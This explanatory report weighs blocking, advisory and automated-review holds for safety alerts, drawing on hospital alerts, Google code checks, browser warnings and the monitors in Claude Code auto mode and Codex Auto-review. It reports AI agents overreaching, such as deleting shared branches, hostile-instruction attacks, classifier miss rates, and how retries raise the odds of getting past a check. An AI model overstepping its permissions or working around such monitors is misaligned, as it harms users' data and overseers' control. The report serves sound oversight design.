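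Research on alerts in general shows the same gap between what clinicians order and what happens to patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care. One found more surgical infections after an alert meant to shorten courses of antibiotics. Randomised trials found better prescribing less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56).

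*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), similarly found moderate-strength evidence that these systems reduce medication errors but low-strength evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs. Most studies measured either benefits or harms but not both, which made the net effect hard to estimate. An earlier compilation, cited in *The effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcomes*, found that the systems changed what clinicians did in 57% of studies but improved patients' outcomes in only 30%.

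These broader reviews combine alerts of every kind, so they can't show whether blocks are better for patients than warnings. They are still evidence against the claim that dismissible warnings are useless. A warning that doctors override 90% of the time may still change the other 10% of orders, which can be a lot across a whole hospital.

### What the successful blocks have in common

Successful blocks fire rarely enough for people to tolerate them. Cleveland Clinic's block averages about 41 stops a day across a large campus and leads to about two successful calls a week. If each of the 278 daily allergy alerts at the hospital in Alabama had needed a phone call, someone would have had to answer one about every five minutes around the clock. One study in the review by Powers and colleagues attributed its users' acceptance of hard stops to their low frequency. In Sherrie Rice's article in the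 magazine CAP Today, Dr Jackups argues that hard stops should be "extremely rare" and a last resort, for cases such as a dose that would kill any patient.

Keeping blocks rare requires sorting alerts by severity first. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study of 2004 data in which doctors accepted all of the most severe drug interaction warnings where the system ranked alerts by severity, but only 34% where it did not. Ranking may have helped doctors notice the serious warnings. But acceptance would also be 100% if the system did not let doctors override the top rank, so the figure may be weak evidence that they paid more attention.

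It is not enough for a hold to fire rarely and for someone to be available to release it. The Philadelphia alert fired about once a day across two hospitals, and a pharmacist could release the order by phone. But some patients whose orders it stopped needed both drugs, and for some of them a delay was dangerous. Cleveland Clinic, by contrast, blocked repeats of tests that doctors agreed they almost never needed twice in a day, and it removed tests from the list when doctors objected.

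When a monitor blocks actions that are sometimes both necessary and urgent, someone must be able to release them before the delay does harm. This is hard to guarantee. At the Shanghai hospital, about one in five reviews timed out even with pharmacists online.

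## The case for holds that only advise

Most of the actions a monitor flags are work that somebody wants done. If the invented firm blocks every flagged action, it stops about 200 harmless actions a day to catch 8 dangerous ones. The person who set an agent its task may see at once that a flagged command is the backup they asked for, while the monitor's only information is that the command copies a lot of data. An advisory hold lets that person continue after a few seconds. Air traffic control uses a similar system. A conflict alert warns the controller that two aircraft may come too close, and the controller decides how to respond.

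A block that fires too often may also protect nobody, because people who cannot get their work done look for a way around it. Some developers, for example, turn off an AI agent's permission prompts altogether. People at least leave a warning switched on if they find it tolerable.

But letting operators decide is only a good idea if they decide well. If they dismiss every warning without reading it, advice achieves nothing.

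### How often clinicians are right to override

Hospital researchers have tested clinicians' judgement by comparing their overrides with patients' records and treatment guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* collects the results, which vary greatly with the type of alert:

| Type of alert | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate (lowest to highest study) |
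|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% to 98% |
| Drug outside the hospital's preferred list | 57% to 83% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |
| Risk to older patients | 14% to 57% |

These ranges come from the study-by-study results, and the review's abstract gives different limits for allergy, interaction and kidney alerts. On either set of figures, clinicians were usually right to override allergy alerts, so a block would mostly have stopped sound prescriptions. But in three of the four studies of kidney alerts, reviewers judged fewer than a third of the overrides appropriate. The review therefore recommends hard stops for interaction, kidney and older-patient alerts that warn of possible harm to patients, and softer ones for allergies and preferred-list substitutions.

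Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. In one intensive care study in the review, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

However, a high share of appropriate overrides does not prove that anyone read the alerts. In the Seoul emergency department, 93% of the alerts were inappropriate, so a doctor who dismissed all of them unread would have been right 93% of the time. The doctors' actual overrides were right 96% of the time, which is barely better. Comparing override rates for the two kinds of alert is more informative. The doctors overrode 96% of the inappropriate alerts but only 54% of the appropriate ones, so they could evidently tell them apart to some extent.

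Reviewers also tended to accept reasons such as "will monitor as recommended", and nobody confirmed that the doctors did so. Some studies examined only a small sample of overrides, and the reviewers could judge only from what the charts recorded. The studies also don't show how much harm a block would have done. Blocking an order would have been a mistake when the override was appropriate, but it might have led to a two-minute phone call or a dangerous delay.

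### Advice that worked despite the overrides

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at why doctors override alerts. It studies a trial at 15 primary care clinics, in which an alert appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert recommended a drug and offered a ready-made order. The doctor had to accept the advice, put it off until the next visit or give a reason for overriding it. This was an advisory hold, though the paper calls it a hard stop.

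The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and put it off another 182 times. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement (283 times), review the chart (188) or talk to the patient (179). Samal and colleagues infer that the doctors had read and understood the advice but had good clinical reasons to wait.

Reasons picked from a list are weak evidence, since the doctors in Alabama admitted to choosing meaningless ones. The 98 comments that doctors typed themselves are more convincing. In many of them, doctors gave facts that the alert was not based on, such as a severe past reaction to the recommended type of drug or normal readings at home. Others showed less thought or patience. One was just "x", and in another a doctor demanded, in capital letters, the removal of an alert that kept the doctor from starting a visit.

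Despite the overrides, the advice changed what doctors did. Those who saw the alerts placed orders in line with the recommendation more often than those who did not (49.9% against 34.6%), and their patients' blood pressure fell further. Doctors signed only about a third of the orders they had begun from within the alert, so some probably acted on the advice later in the visit. A count of overrides alone would have made the alert look like a failure. Blood pressure is a favourable case for advice, though, because a short delay in adjusting treatment usually does little harm.

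### How Google divides its checks

Software companies face the same choice when they check code for mistakes. *Static analysis* tools examine code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, by the company's engineers, describes which of these checks stop work and which only advise.

The strictest checks run in the compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. If one of them finds a fault, the build stops until the developer changes the code. Because this is an outright refusal, Google sets a very high standard for these checks:

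- The developer must be able to understand the error easily and fix it easily.
- The check must concern whether the code is correct, not its style.
- The check must never stop correct code.

Before turning on a new check, the engineers also fix every existing instance of the fault across Google's code, so the check doesn't break projects that already work.

Checks that fall short of this standard appear as comments during code review, when another engineer reads a proposed change. Google allows up to 10% of these warnings to be "effective false positives", meaning warnings after which the developer took no positive action. This corresponds to a precision of at least 90%. The measure is stricter than ordinary precision in one way, because it counts a correct warning as false if the developer didn't understand it and did nothing. The invented firm's monitor, with a precision of 4%, would not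 meet this limit even for advisory comments.

Google enforces the limit through two buttons beside each comment, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If too many people click "Not useful", the team disables the check until its author improves it. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. A later account by Google puts the overall rate of effective false positives just below 5%. Another maker of such tools tries to stay below 20%, according to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019), a programmer's summary of an article by the company.

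The timing of advice matters as well as its accuracy. Google first put warnings on a dashboard, which few developers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings but fixed only 640, partly because many of the bugs were real but unimportant. Developers also ignored compiler warnings that did not stop the build. Google now tries to avoid such warnings by either making a check stop the build or moving it to code review. TechBeacon reports a similar experience at Facebook, where developers fixed more than 70% of the problems from one analysis once they saw them during code review.

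Google's experience also shows that letting people switch off a monitor can keep its faults from being noticed. Developers could once hide the results of particular checks. When Google removed that option, developers complained at once, and their complaints revealed faults that the option had concealed. For example, a check for C++ code had also been running on files in another language, where its results were useless.

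Google's success with advice does not transfer easily to other settings. At Google, another engineer must approve every change, and reviewers usually withhold approval until the developer has dealt with the comments, so the automated advice is part of a review process that can already block changes. Mistakes are also fairly easy to correct, because Google can quickly replace a faulty version of an online service. An AI agent that runs commands directly on a live system may have neither a required reviewer nor a quick way to correct mistakes.

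### What people do when a browser warns them

Web browsers offer a better test of advice on its own, since the user decides alone. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what happened after more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. When a browser is certain of an attack, it shows a page that the user cannot get past. When it might be wrong, it shows a full-page warning that the user can click through. The study covered only the second kind, and found that people clicked through at very different rates:

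| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings in five of the six cases, so advice can work. Precision probably explains much of the difference between the rows. The malware and phishing warnings were almost never wrong, whereas connection warnings often come from a harmless mistake in a website's setup. Nearly half of the people who clicked through a connection warning did so within 1.5 seconds.

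Chrome's users clicked through connection warnings twice as often as Firefox's, a gap that precision cannot explain. One likely cause is that Firefox saved a user's decision about a site and Chrome did not. Suppose that someone turns back from one suspect site and visits another nine times. Firefox would show two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten and record 90% for the same behavior. Chrome also did not let users click through connection warnings on certain important sites. That left less important sites in its figures and could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

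A warning's design also affects whether people heed it. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) tested a new version of Chrome's connection warning with simpler wording, a bright blue button for turning back and a link for continuing that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". In a field experiment, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 30.9% to 58.3%. The new wording in the old design raised it only to 32.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from the new design. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

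The new warning steered people away from the site without helping them judge the risk, so its success is awkward for anyone who defends advice on the ground that operators know best. Users did not understand it much better than the old one. Asked to choose between two possible dangers, 49% picked the right one, about what guessing would produce. Felt and colleagues also could not tell which warnings concerned real attacks, so the extra caution may have consisted largely of people leaving safe sites.

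*Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) reports that users clicked through about a fifth of Chrome's malware warnings on average, close to the 23.2% that Akhawe and Felt had recorded a year earlier.

### When advice comes too late

Advice can't prevent harm that happens before anyone can act on it. For years, Chrome marked unencrypted websites with a "Not Secure" label in the address bar. According to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), the label appeared only after the browser had connected and exposed the user's data. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before making such a connection. The prompt is still advisory, because users can approve the connection themselves, but it appears before their data is exposed.

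Google could do this only because unencrypted sites had become rare. Monica Chew of Mozilla said in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *Proposal*, that about 67% of page views in a test version of its Firefox browser were unencrypted. Chew thought a warning would teach people to ignore it unless that share fell below 1%.

The share is still above that level on some systems, so Google reduced the number of warnings in other ways. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chrome does not keep warning people about a site they visit regularly. It also exempts private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, which are harder to attack. Early figures from the launch show that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, but they don't measure whether people heed the warnings they do see.

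Even a timely warning may reach someone who is too busy to consider it. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched staff prescribe on three heart wards at a London hospital. Prescribers overrode 80% of the 56 alerts during ward rounds, but 51% of the 63 at other times. On rounds, senior doctors generally made the decisions while junior staff typed them in, so the warning went to a hurried person who had not made the decision.

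The difference was greatest for a reminder to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. Prescribers overrode it 14 times out of 15 on rounds and 6 times out of 19 at other times. Junior doctors said they had no time for the assessment before the round moved on and usually did it in the afternoon. Many of these overrides may therefore have been sensible postponements that a better-timed reminder would have avoided.

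The same reminder shows that advice can also delay urgent work. It appeared for every drug and held up the order until the prescriber completed the assessment or gave a reason for skipping it. One prescriber recalled finding that a patient had no potassium prescription because the prescriber had forgotten to press the override button. An advisory hold that waits for a click blocks the action if the operator doesn't notice it.

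Advisory holds also depend on the operator meaning well. A thief who is warned that a payment looks fraudulent will send it anyway, and an AI agent following hostile instructions from a web page may dismiss a warning about them. In such cases, the operator's extra knowledge doesn't justify giving them the final say. A warning alone offers little protection if the harm is also irreversible.

### Checking actions after they run

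Defenders of advisory holds can reply that many mistakes are reversible, so a firm can let a flagged action run. The system records the action and whatever is needed to undo it, and a reviewer checks the record before the damage becomes permanent. The pharmacists' phone calls at the Philadelphia hospitals worked roughly this way.

With later review, reviewers at the hypothetical firm would still have to go through every alert. The benefit is that the 200 harmless actions, and the actions that depended on them, would already have run.

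The drawback is that dangerous actions would also run before review, along with whatever depended on them. If an agent damages a database at nine o'clock and a reviewer notices at noon, restoring the morning's backup could erase three hours of other people's work. The time available for review therefore depends on how quickly other work builds on the action and how long the backup lasts. Some harm, such as the disclosure of a password, starts at once, and restoring a file cannot undo it.

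A log is also no help unless someone reads it. In the blood-pressure trial, Samal and colleagues found eight drug orders that doctors had later cancelled as errors. The mistakes were reversible, but in four cases the patient had to alert the doctor. One patient had noticed an unfamiliar drug in a visit summary, and the doctor replied that the order had probably been a misunderstanding.

Reviewing the log can also improve the monitor. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) analysed six months of alerts at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Of about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. One prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medications, and staff took no action on it 99% of the time. It often fired because a doctor had opened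 the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

Such an alert needs different timing, and neither a stricter hold nor a more attentive doctor would fix it. Others were harder to change, and expert reviewers attributed four of the eight most persistent alerts to regulatory requirements. Staff overrode 98% of the alerts about suicidal thoughts, which an old diagnosis of depression could trigger even when the patient was admitted for something else. The hospital could not safely conclude from this rate alone that the warning was worthless, because the log did not show which of those patients were in danger.

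## The case for letting a second automated check decide

Blocking and advisory holds both depend on someone reading the alerts. At five minutes each, the invented firm's 208 daily alerts would take more than 17 hours to review, and a firm with ten times as many agents would need ten times as many reviewers. Supporters of a third approach would let software settle the routine cases and show people only the ones it can't settle. They argue that someone who sees three held actions a day has time to examine each one.

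Proponents add that the alternative is often no check at all. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak make a similar argument for Cursor, another coding tool: people who see too many prompts stop reading them carefully.

The best-documented example is *auto mode*, the automated approver in Claude Code. Its hold is blocking because the agent can't release its own action. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it the default on several plans in August. In October, the company announced that most Claude apps on those plans would also start in auto mode.

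### How auto mode sorts actions

In the design that Anthropic published in March, each action falls into one of three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has allowed in advance, although auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because version control records them and the user can review them there.
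- A classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier is a language model that decides whether to allow or block the action.

The classifier checks the remaining actions against more than 20 blocking rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It then considers what the user asked for, but doesn't treat an action as authorised just because it serves the user's goal. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the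 copies on their own machine.

Tests supported Anthropic's decision to show the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When the company added the agent's messages and the results of earlier commands, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly requested.

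Some checks in auto mode only issue warnings. The classifier can block an agent from delegating work to another agent, but if it flags the work that comes back, it attaches a warning and lets the results through. A separate program scans web pages and other incoming text for hostile instructions and also adds a warning for the agent.

### Why a second pass cuts false alerts but adds misses

An action stays blocked only if both the classifier's quick first pass and its careful second pass flag it. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the quick pass flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the careful pass reduced that to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, adding the careful pass raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

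Both changes come from the same multiplication:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = 8.5\% \times 4.7\% \approx 0.4\%$$

$$\text{detection rate} = 93.4\% \times 89\% \approx 83\%$$

In each line, the first number is the share of actions that the quick pass flagged. The second is the share of those flags that the careful pass upheld, calculated from Anthropic's totals. Because the second number is always below 100%, the careful pass lowers detection along with false alerts. It is still worthwhile if it clears far more false alerts than true ones, and here it cleared about 95% of the false alerts and 11% of the true ones.

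The invented firm, with 10 dangerous actions among 10,000, would see roughly these results:

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Both passes | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

Letting the second check decide would allow one more dangerous action to run each day and reduce false blocks by about 809. The table combines rates from two test sets, so it illustrates the tradeoff but does not predict what a real firm would see.

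Running the careful pass on every action would avoid the quick pass's misses, but it would take more computation, because the careful pass writes out its reasoning and the quick pass returns only a yes or no. If the firm ran the careful pass only on the actions the quick pass flagged, that pass would handle about 860 actions a day instead of 10,000.

The order also explains why Anthropic made the quick pass flag actions so readily. The careful pass only examines actions that the quick pass has flagged, so it can't catch anything the quick pass misses. A system that blocked an action when *either* pass flagged it would have fewer misses but more false alerts.

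In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change does not mean agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI made a similar tradeoff in an AI reviewer for code changes. It gave up some detection to raise precision, arguing that people bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

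### Why a false refusal usually costs little

False alerts in auto mode cause little disruption, mainly because nobody has to answer them. The agent has instructions to find a safer way without working around the block, and according to Anthropic, a false alert typically leads to one retry.

Letting a second automated check decide matters most in long sessions. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 harmless checked actions has about an 87% chance of at least one false refusal. If each refusal stopped the agent until a person arrived, most overnight jobs of that length would be stalled by morning. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes.

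Auto mode calls a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Scattered false alerts will rarely reach either limit, since 20 of them would take about 5,000 harmless actions at the 0.4% rate. Three refusals in a row suggest that either the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous or the classifier keeps misjudging something legitimate, and a person can tell which.

The limit on retries is also needed for safety, because each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it missed 17% of dangerous attempts and the misses were independent, at least one of three dangerous attempts would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the agent often switches to something harmless, but unlimited retries would still weaken any check that sometimes errs.

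A false refusal does more harm when the agent has no other way to do the task. If the user wants the agent to deploy a new version of a service, no safer action can replace the deployment, and every action that depends on it has to wait. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a list of recently refused actions, from which the user can retry one with manual approval. The rules are stricter for some categories of action. For instance, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

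A count of refusals is weak evidence that the refusals were right. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a refusal, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alerts alone could produce that share at a 0.4% false-positive rate if each session had only 26 harmless checked actions.

### What each test measured

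Anthropic has published error rates from four sets of actions, and they answer different questions:

| Test set | Published | Model behind the classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Blocked 8.5% of harmless actions after the quick pass, 0.4% after both |
| 52 real overreaching actions | March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Missed 6.6% after the quick pass, 17% after both |
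| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Missed 1.8% after the quick pass, 5.7% after both |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | August 2026 | Not stated | Missed 12% before changes to the classifier, 7% after |

The 17% miss rate comes closest to the risk in everyday use, since these were actions the agent had actually tried to take. But it represents only about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because its cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

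Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 actions used to calculate the 0.4% false-positive rate included calls to reading tools and project edits, which never reach the classifier in practice. If they did, the rate is higher among the actions the classifier examines.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and kept another set hidden. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On the hidden set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

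The improvement on the hidden set is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was shown. The fall from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence, because it also includes the attacks that Anthropic had studied. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would attempt unprompted, so the 7% can't replace the 17% as an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use. Anthropic did not publish a new false-positive rate after changing the classifier, so it is unclear whether the classifier now stops more harmless work.

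One comparison uses real outcomes. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The two groups probably differed in other ways, though. Some customers in Vorwerck's account switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual sessions look worse even if people reviewed them well.

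Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned nearly all of these tests, which makes the unfavourable results it published, including the 17% figure, more convincing. An outside group with access to a larger sample of real overreach could answer many more questions.

### Fixed limits instead of judgement

Some critics object to using one language model to check another. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, on the day the feature was released, that he did not trust AI-based protection against hostile instructions because its verdicts are not deterministic. He prefers to run agents in a *sandbox*, an environment with fixed limits on the files and network connections they can reach.

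A sandbox doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. If a password never enters it, an agent inside can't leak that password, either by mistake or because of a hostile web page. Anthropic explains that the limits have to cover both files and the network, because an agent with free access to either could use it to get around the limit on the other.

A sandbox also reduces the number of alerts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside the sandbox. The company concedes Willison's main point, that any probabilistic defence will miss something. It adds that a check based on the user's wishes offers little protection when the harmful request comes from the user, while a blocked network connection works regardless of who made the request.

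Fixed limits have drawbacks. Someone has to configure them for each new tool, and an agent can still damage whatever is inside them. Anthropic once found that data could leave a sandbox through a service the product needed to work, and had to add a narrower control. Its most isolated design also hid the agent's activity from the security software companies run on their computers. A fixed rule also can't distinguish a backup the user requested from an unwanted copy of the same files to the same server.

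These drawbacks are a reason to combine a sandbox with a language model. The sandbox can contain the ordinary work, so the model has to check only the actions that need to go outside it.

### How Codex Auto-review compares

OpenAI built its system, Auto-review, around that division. Codex works inside a sandbox and must ask before crossing its limits. A separate agent, which takes the place of the user, approves or refuses each request. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation, shows several differences from Anthropic's design:

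| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that need a verdict | Those outside the allowed tools and project edits | Those that would cross the sandbox's limits or otherwise need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's commands | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant commands with their results |
| Refusals that interrupt the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

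OpenAI's reviewer gets much of the context that Anthropic withholds, and it can look up missing facts itself, though it rarely does. Neither company has published a test that varies only this choice across both products, so it is hard to say which is better.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's results from April, when the automated reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions within the company, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

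The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had themselves approved. Its false-positive rate on such requests was 0.9% if the users were always right, but users sometimes approve things they shouldn't, so some of the refusals may have been correct. Because most actions never leave the sandbox, the same refusals amount to only 0.07% of all actions. None of these figures is directly comparable to Anthropic's 0.4%, which has a different denominator.

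The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, while auto mode caught 83% of its 52 real ones, but the difference in cases could easily explain the gap. The reviewer also caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used hostile instructions when the test covered running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. That fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering, although OpenAI considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

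Only one published test compares the products directly. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 hostile-instruction scenarios ten times each on the versions available in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

That result reflects the agents more than the reviewers. Without permission checks, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. With full access, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review and its sandbox therefore prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. By the time Anthropic published the comparison in August, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review that could change the result.

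OpenAI's testers found that its reviewer wrongly approved some commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox, for example by allowing one specific test command, before making the reviewer more lenient.

### Which decisions stay with people

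Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the check replaces. Catching 83% of overreaching actions is a large improvement for someone who had turned off permission prompts. Anthropic grants that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who examined every command carefully, but argues that few users are so careful. It cites a study in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did.

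Even so, a 17% miss rate at the invented firm would let through about 50 dangerous actions a month. The firm could accept that if it could undo them all, but not if one might erase its customers' records. In August 2026, after its favourable tests, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer at Gusto does this by leaving auto mode and checking each command by hand when a session touches live systems. The Nuro engineer does the same before the agent sends comments on a colleague's code.

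Those users have to remember to switch. Anthropic's Claude Code team has automated that decision for code changes, which arrive faster than people can read them. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a company post from October 2026, the number of changes entering Anthropic's main code repository grew from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. In the Claude Code team's own repository, a classifier sorts each change by risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation fixes, need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews. Medium-risk changes need one approval and high-risk changes two.

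A second classifier can send a code change to a human reviewer even when the risk level doesn't require it. Either classifier can therefore trigger human review, whereas in auto mode an action stays blocked only if both passes flag it. This takes more of people's time but makes it less likely that a risky change gets through unseen.

The team also tracks the share of changes it has to reverse. That share fell by more than 40% between June and September, while the number of merged changes more than doubled. The process changed in many other ways too, including more testing before review, so the fall can't show how well the risk classifier works.

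Anthropic began offering customers a similar tool in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes Claude Approvals, which approves routine code changes under a policy the team writes and leaves the rest to people. Anthropic recommends that most customers run it in an observe-only mode before requiring its approval to merge code.

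## Whether false alarms make people ignore true ones

People who hold each of the three positions assume something different about attention. Supporters of blocking assume that operators who have seen many false alerts will dismiss a true one. Defenders of advisory holds assume that operators can still pick out the true one. People who prefer a second automated check assume that a reviewer who sees few alerts will examine each one properly.

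To test whether false alarms make people ignore true ones, a study must measure whether people respond less often, or more slowly, to *true* alerts when they also receive many false ones. Few studies measure this directly. People often cite overall response rates, but these can change even when people treat true alerts the same way. Suppose that operators at the invented firm stop for 7 of the 8 true alerts each day and dismiss everything else. With 200 false alerts a day, they dismiss 201 of 208 alerts, or 97%. If a better monitor cut the false alerts to 40, they would dismiss 41 of 48, or 85%. That would look like a recovery from alert fatigue, even though they responded to true alerts exactly as before.

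### Four explanations

Researchers use "alert fatigue" for several different processes, which lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Why people respond less | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Repetition makes an alert less noticeable | Response to a new alert starts high and then declines, even if the alert is accurate |
| Overload | People have too much to do or too much to read | Response falls when work or alerts pile up, and recovers when they ease |
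| Loss of trust | False alerts convince people that the monitor is generally bad | People also doubt its accurate alerts, and doubt its silence |
| Reasonable discounting | People learn that a certain kind of alert is usually wrong or unimportant | Response depends on how likely and how serious the danger is, and people still act on true alerts they can recognise |

The remedy also depends on why reviewers ignore alerts. A new colour or sound might help if they have become desensitised, but it would not help if they are overloaded. Reviewers who have good reason to discount alerts need a more precise monitor or more information about each alert.

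Even when it is reasonable to discount alerts, doing so can let a dangerous action through. If true and false alerts look alike, a person at the invented firm who dismisses them all will be right 96% of the time but will let through every dangerous action the monitor caught.

### What false alarms did in the laboratory

Psychologists who study alarms distinguish two ways of depending on a monitor. *Compliance* is acting on the monitor's alerts, and *reliance* is relaxing when there are none, for example by getting on with other work. In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, because they make alerts less believable, while misses should weaken only reliance, because they make silence less reassuring.

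Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this theory on 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Some students worked unaided, and others had an automated aid that announced failures in a synthesised voice. One version of the aid was perfect, one gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and one missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms.

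| | No aid | Perfect aid | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Agreed with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Time to respond when a true alarm sounded (or to an equivalent failure, if unaided) | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell failures from normal readings, and a score of 0 means they are guessing. Students whose aid gave false alarms had the lowest score, below even students with no aid. But they rarely ignored true alarms, agreeing with 93% of them. They took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge before answering.

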